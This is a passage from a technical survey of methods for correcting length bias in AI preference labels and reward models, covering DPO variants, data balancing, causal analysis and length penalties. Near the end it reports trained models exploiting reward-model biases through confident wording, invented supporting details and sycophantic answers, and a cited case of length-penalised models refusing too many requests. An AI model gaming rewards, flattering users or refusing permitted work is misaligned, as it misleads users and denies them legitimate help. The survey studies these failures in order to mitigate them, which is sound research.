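Kim and colleagues also tried two direct corrections for length in iterative DPO. One added a length penalty to the labels, and the other replaced the DPO loss with the R-DPO loss, which includes a length penalty. Penalizing length in the labels barely shortened the answers, from 1,709 characters to 1,689, and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 13.13% to 12.19%. R-DPO shortened them to 1,613 characters at almost the same win rate, 13.07%.

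This comparison probably understates what a penalty can do. The researchers tried three penalties in the first round, where average lengths ranged only from 1,406 to 1,433 characters, and then used the one that gave the shortest answers in that round for all four rounds. They didn't search for the value that closes the length gap, whereas DICE does so in every round. They also didn't add a penalty to SPA, which gave the longest answers and is the closest comparison for PFP.

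### Whether the matching helped

To find out which parts of PFP mattered, Kim and colleagues kept the system prompts and changed how they chose the features.

| How PFP chose the features | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.58% | 1,211 | 6.76 |
| From the classifiers | 12.52% | 1,226 | 6.45 |
| From the classifiers, adjusted to the trusted distribution | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |
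| The same, with 10,000 steps of adjustment instead of 100 | 12.25% | not reported | 6.81 |

Answers were almost as short with random features as with matched ones, so the control over length must come mainly from the system prompts. One likely reason is that these prompts call for many different kinds of answer, so no single style can win every pair.

Matching seemed to raise the win rate by 2.7 points over the unadjusted classifiers. But running the adjustment for longer, which should bring the average closer to the trusted distribution, removed the whole gain. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information about individual prompts. The difference may also be partly chance, since PFP's three runs differed by about a point and most of the other versions were apparently run only once.

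Even the standard version only roughly matched the trusted distribution. The share of depth fell from 82.0% to 61.4%, below the target of 65.5%. Kim and colleagues report one sub-feature from each dimension, and all five slightly overshot their targets.

### What PFP leaves unmatched

The constraint applies to the mix of features that PFP assigns to prompts, not to the labels. In the example with four prompts, an assignment that paired the unit conversion with depth and the explanation of vaccines with brevity could reach the same 65% average. PFP relies on the classifiers to prevent such mismatches, but in most dimensions they are right only about half the time.

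PFP also doesn't fix the link between a feature and the label. It gives both responses in a pair the same five sub-features, which should make it harder for the labeler to reward any one of those sub-features, but the responses still differ in other ways. If both are meant to be deep and formal, and the implicit reward is always higher for the longer one, the distribution of assigned features still matches perfectly. The calculation uses none of the statistics from earlier sections, such as how often the longer response wins.

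PFP also matches each dimension separately, so the share of each feature can be right while the combinations of features are wrong, as in the raking example.

The trusted distribution has its own problems. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the distribution reflects GPT-4o's explanations of GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4o also had to name a sub-feature in every dimension, even dimensions irrelevant to the choice, such as harmlessness in a comparison of two dinner recipes.

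Most importantly, PFP covers only the 25 sub-features on its list. Hedging and flattery aren't among them, so a labeler could start to favor either without affecting the match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a predefined list can't remove every bias, and warn that trusting the trained model completely could be dangerous. Tools can find more features to add to the list, but someone still has to run them and decide which of their findings are biases.

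### Pairs that show the feature without the quality

Another way to generate data is to show the labeler that a feature isn't a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In their rewriting experiment, a reward model had favored these features and people had slightly disliked them.

To help measure each bias on its own, the language model exaggerated a feature of the response, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original response, cancels most side effects of the rewriting. The skew is how often a reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and the miscalibration is how often its preference differs from that of the majority of three people. The skew should match how often people prefer the exaggerated version, which isn't necessarily zero or 50%. For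 length, people preferred the padded version 33.7% of the time, and the reward models did so 60.1% of the time.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the new version was still labeled as rejected. For example, if the rejected response was a plain paragraph, GPT-4o turned it into a list, which was then paired with the original chosen response. The team made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases added ordinary pairs to keep the data realistic, and fine-tuned the existing reward models on the result.

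Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results varied greatly by feature.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
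| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The reward models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. On flattery and structure, they moved slightly further from people's judgments, though with 100 test pairs per feature, these increases in miscalibration could be due to chance. Before the correction, the models favored flattery less than people did and structure about as much, so the new pairs overcorrected by lowering both preferences.

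This outcome follows from the design, because the response with the feature loses in every rewritten pair, so the model learns that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. The researchers use the human skew only afterwards, to check the result. A developer could turn the method into a form of matching by adding rewritten pairs until the skew reaches the human value, and adding none if it is already there. That would require human judgments on rewritten pairs for each feature, which is a different kind of trusted data from the usual preference dataset.

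*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* instead proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. It shows that for a simple class of models, ordinary preference training makes a model rely on an irrelevant feature if that feature is more common in chosen responses or correlates with something that does improve them. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this reliance, but adding ties does. If two tied responses differ only in their bullet points, a model can give them equal scores only by giving bullet points no weight. Ties don't teach the model to dislike the feature, but as with length balancing, using them makes sense only if the feature's proper weight is zero.

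Correcting several features together also worked in experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who pooled 500 rewritten pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate. The RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

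### Length as an instruction

A third approach trains the labeler to treat length as something a user can ask for. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* starts from evidence that reward models' choices depend little on the prompt. When the researchers replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, the models still picked the same response in more than 85% of pairs.

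One remedy is to add a length limit to some prompts and prefer the response that stays within it. Reward models quickly learned to prefer those responses, but they got worse at judging content, partly because the response with better content sometimes had to be rejected for being too long.

Response-conditioned training avoids that conflict by comparing two prompts for the same response. Suppose that the chosen response to a prompt has 200 words and the rejected one has 300. One new comparison takes the chosen response and prefers the original prompt to a version that adds "use 150 words or less", since the response breaks that limit. The other takes the rejected response and prefers a version that adds "use 350 words or less" to the original prompt, since the response meets it. Other pairs use minimum lengths. For a reward model $r$, the loss on these comparisons is

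$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x_1, y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_2, y_l) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x_1$ adds a limit that the chosen response $y_w$ breaks, $x_2$ adds one that the rejected response $y_l$ meets, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The reward model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary pairs. A program can write the limits, so the method needs no other language model, but it roughly doubles the training data.

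Both kinds of comparison are necessary. If the prompt with a limit always lost, the model could learn to give such prompts low scores. A Llama-3.1-8B reward model identified the better response 72.4% of the time when trained with both kinds, 52–59% with only one, and 55.6% with neither. In the test set, GPT-4o had rewritten every pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter, so always picking the longer response would score 50%.

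It isn't obvious why this should reduce length bias. A bonus for length adds the same amount to both sides of each new comparison, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the loss. The ordinary pairs, in which the longer response wins about 60% of the time, remain in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to explicitly recognize length stops using it as a stand-in for quality. Another possibility is that the new comparisons force the model to read the prompt, because the prompt is the only difference between the two sides.

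The DPO version needs the probability of a prompt given a response, which language models don't compute directly. Bayes' rule turns this into the joint probability of the prompt and the response, which a model can calculate by scoring the tokens of both.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those from before DPO in 58.1% of cases, compared with 49.1% for R-DPO and 46.3% for ordinary DPO. The answers were also less than half as long as those from either alternative. A judge bias toward longer answers would have lowered the method's score, so the gain in quality is probably real.

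But the method doesn't make the pairs match any statistic from the trusted dataset. The new comparisons don't determine how often the longer response should win when the prompt sets no length limit, which is the usual case in self-labeled data. A developer would have to measure that rate afterwards and correct it by other means. The method is also easiest to apply to features that a user can specify and a program can count, such as words or bullet points. For flattery, a judge would have to decide whether a response had followed the instruction, and that judge could have its own biases.

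## When does a balanced dataset produce an unbiased model?

Preference data usually don't meet the conditions under which balancing a feature in the training data makes the trained model ignore it. This is true even if the developer has picked the right feature and measured it perfectly.

Balanced data, an unbiased model and correct labels are three different things. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, flipping labels at random produced the trusted win rate but left 30% of the labels wrong. Correct labels don't guarantee an unbiased model either, since a reward model can use length as a shortcut if the longer response is usually better. A model that ignores length can still have learned from labels that are wrong for other reasons.

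### Joint balancing and four causal graphs

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when balancing leads to an unbiased model. They study joint balancing, which weights the examples so that the label $Y$ becomes statistically independent of a feature $Z$. If $X$ is the input and $P$ the original distribution, the balanced distribution is

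$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

For preference pairs, $Y$ can be which response won (the first or the second) and $Z$ which one is longer. If the longer response wins 80% of the time and the responses are in random order, each "longer wins" pair gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and each "shorter wins" pair gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. After weighting, the longer response wins half the time. Replacing 0.25 with the trusted dataset's frequencies gives the earlier weights of 0.75 and 2.

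Whether balancing works depends on how the data came about. Schrouff and colleagues describe this process with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. They ask whether a model trained on the balanced data is robust, meaning that its error stays the same if the link between label and feature changes, and whether it is as accurate as any model could be.

| How the data arise | Test case | Robust? | As accurate as possible? |
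|---|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the input, and a hidden common cause links label and feature | Digits with colored noise | Yes | Yes |
| The input determines the label, and a hidden common cause links label and feature | Helpfulness of reviews | Yes | No |
| As with the digits, but a second feature also correlates with the label | Digits with noise and a cross | No | No |
| As with the digits, but part of the input depends on both label and feature | Digits whose noise color depends on both | No | No |

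In the digit experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. The top of each image contained noise, which was red in 95% of the images labeled low and 10% of those labeled high, and blue in the rest. A network trained on these images had 93.7% accuracy when the color pattern stayed the same, but 71.7% when color had no link to the digit, and 38.0% in its worst group. After training on balanced images, accuracy was 87.1% on similar images, 88.0% on images without the link, and 83.6% in the worst group. A simple classifier could no longer identify the color from the network's internal representation.

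The review experiment used the text of Amazon reviews to predict whether readers had found them helpful. The researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my", and a hidden variable linked the suffix to the rating. A model trained without joint balancing was 65.8% accurate with the link in place and 55.8% accurate without it. With joint balancing, accuracy was 57.4% with the link and 58.3% without it, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 9.2% to 39.9%.

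Schrouff and colleagues treat the drop from 65.8% to 57.4% as harm caused by balancing, but part of it is only the loss of a shortcut. Another of their tests is better evidence that balancing can make a model worse. They added a penalty that discouraged predictions from depending on the suffix. At the same penalty strength, models trained on the unbalanced reviews were more accurate than models trained on the balanced ones, however strong the link was in the test data.

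Because a review's content influences its label, weighting examples by both label and suffix creates a link between content and suffix, even though the two were unrelated in the original data. A model that then ignores everything related to the suffix also loses some useful information about the content.

Balancing fails in the last graph for a different reason. Suppose an answer looks thorough if it is good, padded, or both, and that half of all answers are good and half are padded, independently. Quality and padding are then balanced. But a model whose only input is whether an answer looks thorough will predict a 2/3 chance of being good for answers that do and zero for answers that don't. Its average prediction is therefore 2/3 for padded answers and 1/3 for unpadded ones. When Schrouff and colleagues colored the digit noise by the same "either or both" rule, accuracy fell from 90.3% on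 the balanced training distribution to 67.2% on ordinary images, and to zero in the worst group.

Balancing a dataset is provably enough to produce an unbiased model if two conditions hold in the original data. Among examples with the same label, the relevant part of the input must be unrelated to the feature. Among examples with the same feature value, the rest of the input must be unrelated to both the label and the relevant part. The model must also be able to separate the relevant part from the rest, which balancing can't ensure.

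On real data, balancing can reduce a model's bias without eliminating it. In celebrity photographs, where blond hair was much rarer among men than women, balancing raised a hair-color classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%.

### Where preference labeling fits

Preference labeling is closest to the review experiment, because the labeler reads the text before choosing a label. It shares the last graph's problem that length cannot be fully separated from quality. A biased labeler also lets length itself influence the label, which makes preference labeling worse than all four graphs in that respect.

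A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that better content adds 2 points to a response's score and being longer adds 1, whatever the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer response wins 95% of the time when it has the better content and 27% of the time when it doesn't. The developer then weights the pairs to change the longer response's overall win rate from $R$ to a target $T$. These weights shift the log-odds of a "longer wins" label by the same amount for every pair. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly therefore learns a length bonus of

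$$b_{\text{left}} = 1 - \big[\operatorname{logit}(R) - \operatorname{logit}(T)\big], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the results for two target win rates, 50% and the rate that trusted annotators would produce if they valued content as the labeler does but ignored length. The last two columns show how often the trained model prefers the longer of two equally good responses. Before weighting, it did so 73% of the time.

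| Longer response is truly better | Longer response wins before weighting | Preference for length after balancing to 50% | Preference for length after matching the trusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| 68% of pairs | 73% | 50% | 63% |
| 80% of pairs | 82% | 38% | 62% |

Balancing a dataset so that the longer response wins 50% of the time can leave much of the length bias, remove it exactly or reverse it, depending on how often the longer response should win. The data look equally balanced in all three cases. Matching the longer response's win rate in the trusted dataset avoids the reversal but removes only about half of the bonus for length.

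Matching even a perfectly accurate trusted rate fails here because weighting changes the mix of pairs, as in the earlier example, and an unbiased labeler would produce a different rate on the new mix.

A length penalty works better in this example. If the developer lowers the longer response's score until the labeler picks it at the rate in the trusted dataset, the penalty will be exactly 1 point, because relabeling doesn't change the mix of pairs. Real biases vary by prompt and length, so a single penalty wouldn't work as well.

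For tasks like the reviews, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalizing the model's dependence on the feature without balancing the data first. The correlation term in Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, is such a penalty. But the recommendation assumes that the relevant content is unrelated to the feature, which may not hold for length because better answers are often longer.

### Too little balancing and too much

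A developer might respond by balancing more finely, for example across combinations of length, bullet points and prompt type. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that finer balancing can't remove every misleading pattern without also removing what the model should learn.

One example of too little balancing is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". The same can happen with preference pairs. If a labeler picks the longer response when it contains bullet points and the shorter one otherwise, length may be balanced overall even though the labeler relies on it in every pair.

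The natural remedy, balancing combinations of features too, can remove the signal, because the label sometimes depends on those combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky use a task in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pair of inputs means adding each combination again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes every misleading pattern and keeps enough of the signal.

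Some researchers doubt that a fully balanced dataset is desirable. When context is missing, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A fully balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning these defaults. A preference for detail in answers to "explain" requests is a similar default. It is sometimes wrong, but it helps when a reward model can't tell which answer is better.

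This argument is strongest against balancing everything to 50%. A developer who wants to correct one known feature doesn't need to remove all misleading correlations, and matching a trusted rate keeps the default at the strength people gave it. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations and improve generalization.

### When ignoring a feature raises error

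Even if a correction makes the model ignore length, the model's judgments can get worse. One reason is that length carries information about quality. But Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information to the rest of the input.

Their explanation concerns how a model generalizes to things absent from its training data. In their example, adapted here to preference data, an answer's quality is 2 points per unit of relevance plus 2 points per unit of completeness. Its length is 1 unit per unit of relevance plus 1.5 units per unit of completeness. The only training example has a relevance of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its length is 1 and its quality is 2.

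Many sets of weights fit this example, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without length, the model gives relevance a weight of 2 and completeness a weight of 0. With length, it gives relevance and length a weight of 1 each. Completeness adds 1.5 units of length, so it now raises the score by 1.5, much closer to the true 2. Removing length therefore makes the model worse at scoring complete answers, but it would have helped if completeness had made answers shorter.

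Balance doesn't determine whether removing the feature lowers or raises the error. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of labels and feature values, one can construct two sets of test data with those same labels and feature values, such that removing the feature lowers the error on one and raises it on the other.

In one experiment, networks learned from 1,000 photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with and without information about earrings. Leaving out the earrings lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore earrings without lipstick, but fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for those who wore both. Correcting for length may similarly improve judgments of padded answers and worsen judgments of answers that are long because they are thorough. In a separate test with digits, the drop in overall accuracy shrank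 as the training set grew, so this drop may matter less for large preference datasets.

Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with unlabeled data. They labeled it using a model with access to the feature, then trained a second model on those labels without the feature. In their linear theory, the two models make identical predictions because the second can reconstruct the feature's influence from the rest of the input. A reward model that doesn't receive length as an input can likewise reconstruct its influence from the text. In their experiments, the second model matched the first less closely, and accuracy for people with only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

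### How often balancing helps

The broadest count of how often added data helps comes from *When More is Less* (2023), in which Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. For each of nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of hospitals, they checked whether adding the second hospital's data improved the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals.

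Adding data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases. Disease rates differ between the datasets, so a model trained on data from two hospitals can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. The hospital is easy to identify from an X-ray, and a network could tell two groups of hospitals apart almost perfectly from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by dropping images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals.

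| Effect of adding the second hospital | Cases | Effect of balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt | 47 | Better than unbalanced data in 45 cases, and in 33 of those also better than one hospital alone |
| Helped | 61 | Worse than unbalanced data in 26 cases |

Balancing almost always helped where the shortcut had done visible harm, but it hurt in 43% of the other cases. Much of the harm from balancing probably came from discarding images, because the share of tasks that balancing hurt fell from 27% to 16% when the researchers held the dataset size fixed. Balancing helped most where the hospitals' disease rates differed most, which suggests correcting large mismatches and leaving small ones alone.

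These figures may be too optimistic for preference data. Balancing can work without drawbacks when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray or a digit affects its image. Length also has some bearing on whether an answer is good, unlike the hospital, which is irrelevant to whether a patient is ill.

### Length-balanced reward models

*A Long Way to Go* contains the most direct early test for language models. Balancing the data by length lowered reward-model accuracy on all three datasets. To measure how strongly each reward model still favored length, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length.

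| Training data | Correlation before balancing | After length balancing | After random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| RLCD (responses written by a model) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets and barely changed it on RLCD. RLCD is the most similar of the three to self-labeled data, because a model wrote both responses and no person chose between them. The RLCD finding is a single result from 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it shows directly that a reward model can learn to favor length from length-balanced data.

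A possible reason is that reward models learn most from a small number of easy pairs. When the researchers tracked each training pair's score difference over several epochs, most differences stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labeled better.

The last column shows random pairing, a correction that isn't based on length. It adds pairs in which a rejected response is preferred to a response to a different prompt, so the model has to judge whether a response fits the prompt. Random pairing weakened the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. However, the less preferred responses in the added pairs were chosen responses in the original data and so tended to be longer, which means the method may partly have balanced length too.

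The effects on trained language models were also mixed. On Stack, answers averaged 203 tokens before reinforcement learning, 257 after training with the ordinary reward model and 148 with the balanced one. Simulated annotators preferred the balanced version to the ordinary one 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers grew from 59 tokens to 94 with the ordinary reward model and 82 with the balanced one, and the balanced version won only 44% of comparisons.

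### A loss that treats long and short responses differently

Balanced pairs can also produce a biased model if the training method is sensitive to length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO is, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens and longer responses contribute more terms. They expect this to inflate the reward difference when the chosen response is longer and shrink it when the chosen response is shorter.

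To test this, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each subset and on the full dataset, using both DPO and their own variant, SamPO. For each pair, SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has, and adds up only those tokens' terms.

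| Training pairs | Average on five benchmarks, DPO | Average on five benchmarks, SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The model scored 49.69 before this training, so DPO on the "always shorter" pairs lowered its score severely. SamPO on the same pairs lowered it very little, which suggests that DPO's loss function caused more of the drop than the labels did. A model trained with DPO would therefore not learn equally from pairs that favor longer responses and pairs that favor shorter ones, even if the dataset had the same number of each.

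The exact mechanism is less certain, because a larger reward difference also lowers the weight DPO gives a pair, which works against the effect Lu and colleagues describe. SamPO also did not fully stop answers from getting longer. On AlpacaEval, Tülu 2's answers averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 9.99% to 15.02% with DPO and 17.60% with SamPO.

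### Data curated against verbosity

The mathematics test described earlier, from *One Bias After Another*, covered five reward models. The developers of the four newer models had curated their training data to try to remove a preference for long answers. The fifth, DeBERTa, is older and had no such curation.

| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct answer to the wrong one | Prefers the padded correct answer to the wrong one |
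|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and it favored whichever answer was padded. The newer models could tell them apart, but padding the correct answer made them more likely to choose a shorter, wrong one. The experiment didn't include versions of the newer models trained without the curation, so it can't prove that curation caused the reversal. It does show that preparing the data with verbosity in mind hadn't made the models neutral about length.

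The researchers then corrected the models directly by removing a "length direction" from every internal activation. They computed this direction as the difference between a reward model's average activations on padded correct answers and on concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill had come almost entirely from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

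A simple correlation between length and score would have been misleading for some of these models. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27), even though the model penalized padding in the mathematics test. Longer answers in the benchmark may often have been better, and the correlation also mixes responses to different prompts.

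## What happens to features that nobody measured?

Removing length from the labels can give a labeler's other preferences more influence over which response wins, as in the earlier example with bullet points. Whether the trained model improves depends on how strong the unmeasured features are and how they relate to length.

### A hidden feature in the score

Suppose that each response has a length $L$, a hidden feature $H$ that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone, and other quality $Q$. The three are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Length is worth a little and tone is worth nothing, but the labeler overvalues length and also rewards tone:

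$$\text{true quality} = 0.3L + Q, \qquad S = 1.3L + Q + H$$

The labeler pairs the responses with the highest and lowest scores $S$. In the normal model used earlier for DICE, the expected difference between them in any property $X$ is $d_K\,\text{Cov}(X,S)/\sigma_S$, where $d_K$ depends only on the number of responses. Dividing by $d_K$ gives the labeler's pull toward $X$ at equal selection strength. Before any correction, the pulls toward the hidden feature and toward true quality are

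$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.3^2+1+1}} = 0.52, \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 1.3 + 1}{\sqrt{1.3^2+1+1}} = 0.72$$

A penalty that closes the length gap subtracts 1.3 times length from the score, where 1.3 is the regression slope of score on length. This leaves $Q + H$. The pull toward $H$ rises to $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$, while the pull toward true quality falls from 0.72 to 0.71. The chosen and rejected responses now have the same average length, but the difference in their tone is 36% larger than before.

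Matching a trusted length gap works better in this example. Annotators who judged only by true quality would produce a length gap of 0.29. The developer can match that gap by lowering the labeler's weight on length from 1.3 to 0.42.

| Labeler's score | Pull toward length | Pull toward hidden feature | Pull toward true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: $1.3L + Q + H$ | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
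| Matched to the trusted gap: $0.42L + Q + H$ | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Gap closed to zero: $Q + H$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Matching the trusted dataset improves the labels because it keeps some of the useful information in length. However, it increases the bias toward tone almost as much as closing the length gap does.

Suppose length has no bearing on quality, so true quality is just $Q$, and a labeler scores responses by $L + Q + H$, where $L$ is length and $H$ is confidence. Removing length raises the pulls toward both $Q$ and $H$ from 0.58 to 0.71, so the labels become more accurate about quality but also more biased toward confident responses. A correction for length can't prevent this, because $Q$ and $H$ enter the score in the same way.

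Reweighting has a similar side effect. A shorter response beats a longer one only if the rest of its score is high enough to make up for the length bonus. The pairs that gain weight therefore tend to have large differences in $Q$, $H$ or both.

### When the hidden feature goes with length

Few features are independent of length. If longer answers also tend to sound more confident, a length penalty also weakens the labeler's preference for a confident tone. With a correlation of 0.5 between length ($L$) and tone ($H$), closing the gap lowers the pull toward tone from 0.74 to 0.57 and raises the pull toward true quality from 0.69 to 0.76.

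Confident answers may instead be shorter, because hedges and qualifications take up words. The preference for length then partly offsets the preference for tone, so removing the preference for length makes tone affect the labels more. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confident tone, the pull toward tone rises from 0.23 to 0.57, while the pull toward true quality falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The length gap is zero after the correction in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which of the two happened.

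These results assume that the labeler ranks responses. Reinforcement learning can use the scores themselves, and then the outcome depends more directly on the correlation between the hidden feature and length. In a model that Lamparth and colleagues analyze, removing a length bonus of $a$ changes the trained model's average level of the hidden feature by $-a\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that correlation in the reference model's responses. The average rises if the feature is correlated with shorter responses, falls if it is correlated with longer ones, and stays the same if it is uncorrelated with length.

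### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when correcting for one feature pushes the trained model toward exploiting another. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four answers and reinforced those that a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored above the group's average.

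They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. At each setting, they trained four models for 600 steps each, using different random seeds. The models then answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
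|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The control models were trained with the same reward model and prompts but without a penalty, and their accuracy, confidence and calibration stayed about the same. The penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused the changes in the models trained with it.

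The strongest penalty also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by saying that the reward model probably gives confident wording higher scores. A hedge adds tokens and may also lower the score, so a length penalty further favors dropping it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they didn't measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after they penalized length.

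Most of the growth in calibration error also came from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 19 points wider with the strongest penalty than with none, with 15 points coming from falling accuracy and 4 from rising confidence. Shorter training answers might have harmed factual recall independently of confidence, although the steady MMLU scores make a general loss of ability unlikely.

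The size of the penalty matters too. A penalty of 4 left answers at 188 tokens, close to their original 192, as a correction that only reversed the growth in length would, and its drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. A penalty of 8 made answers shorter than they had been before training and clearly reduced accuracy, though the size of the loss is uncertain (the 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52%).

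A developer would have trouble predicting which unmeasured feature will increase. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model in which 10 of 17 candidate features raised its scores but made answers worse, according to a separate judge. These features included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from an official and invented supporting details. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models trained with a length penalty became too cautious and refused too many requests, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence.

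This experiment subtracted a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning, so applying its result to self-labeled pairs is an inference. A similar side effect is plausible because subtracting a penalty from the labeler's scores also changes the labels. But the developer usually chooses that penalty to reach a target gap, while Lamparth and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs in each round, so the model has less opportunity to find new ways to raise its score.

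### Shorter answers and sycophancy

A length penalty might also strengthen sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They included a post only if other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model marked whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

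Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others on average, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140). One likely reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. A length penalty that ignores content would favor the sycophantic answer.

The link between answer length and sycophancy depends on how one measures sycophancy. Each model also gave a separate one-word verdict on the same posts, and these verdicts had no reliable relation to answer length. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change how often models abandoned an answer when a user questioned it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which training a model to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other, which suggests a correlation in the opposite direction. Given the association among the eight models, a length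 penalty could promote sycophancy, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does.

### Precedents in image classification

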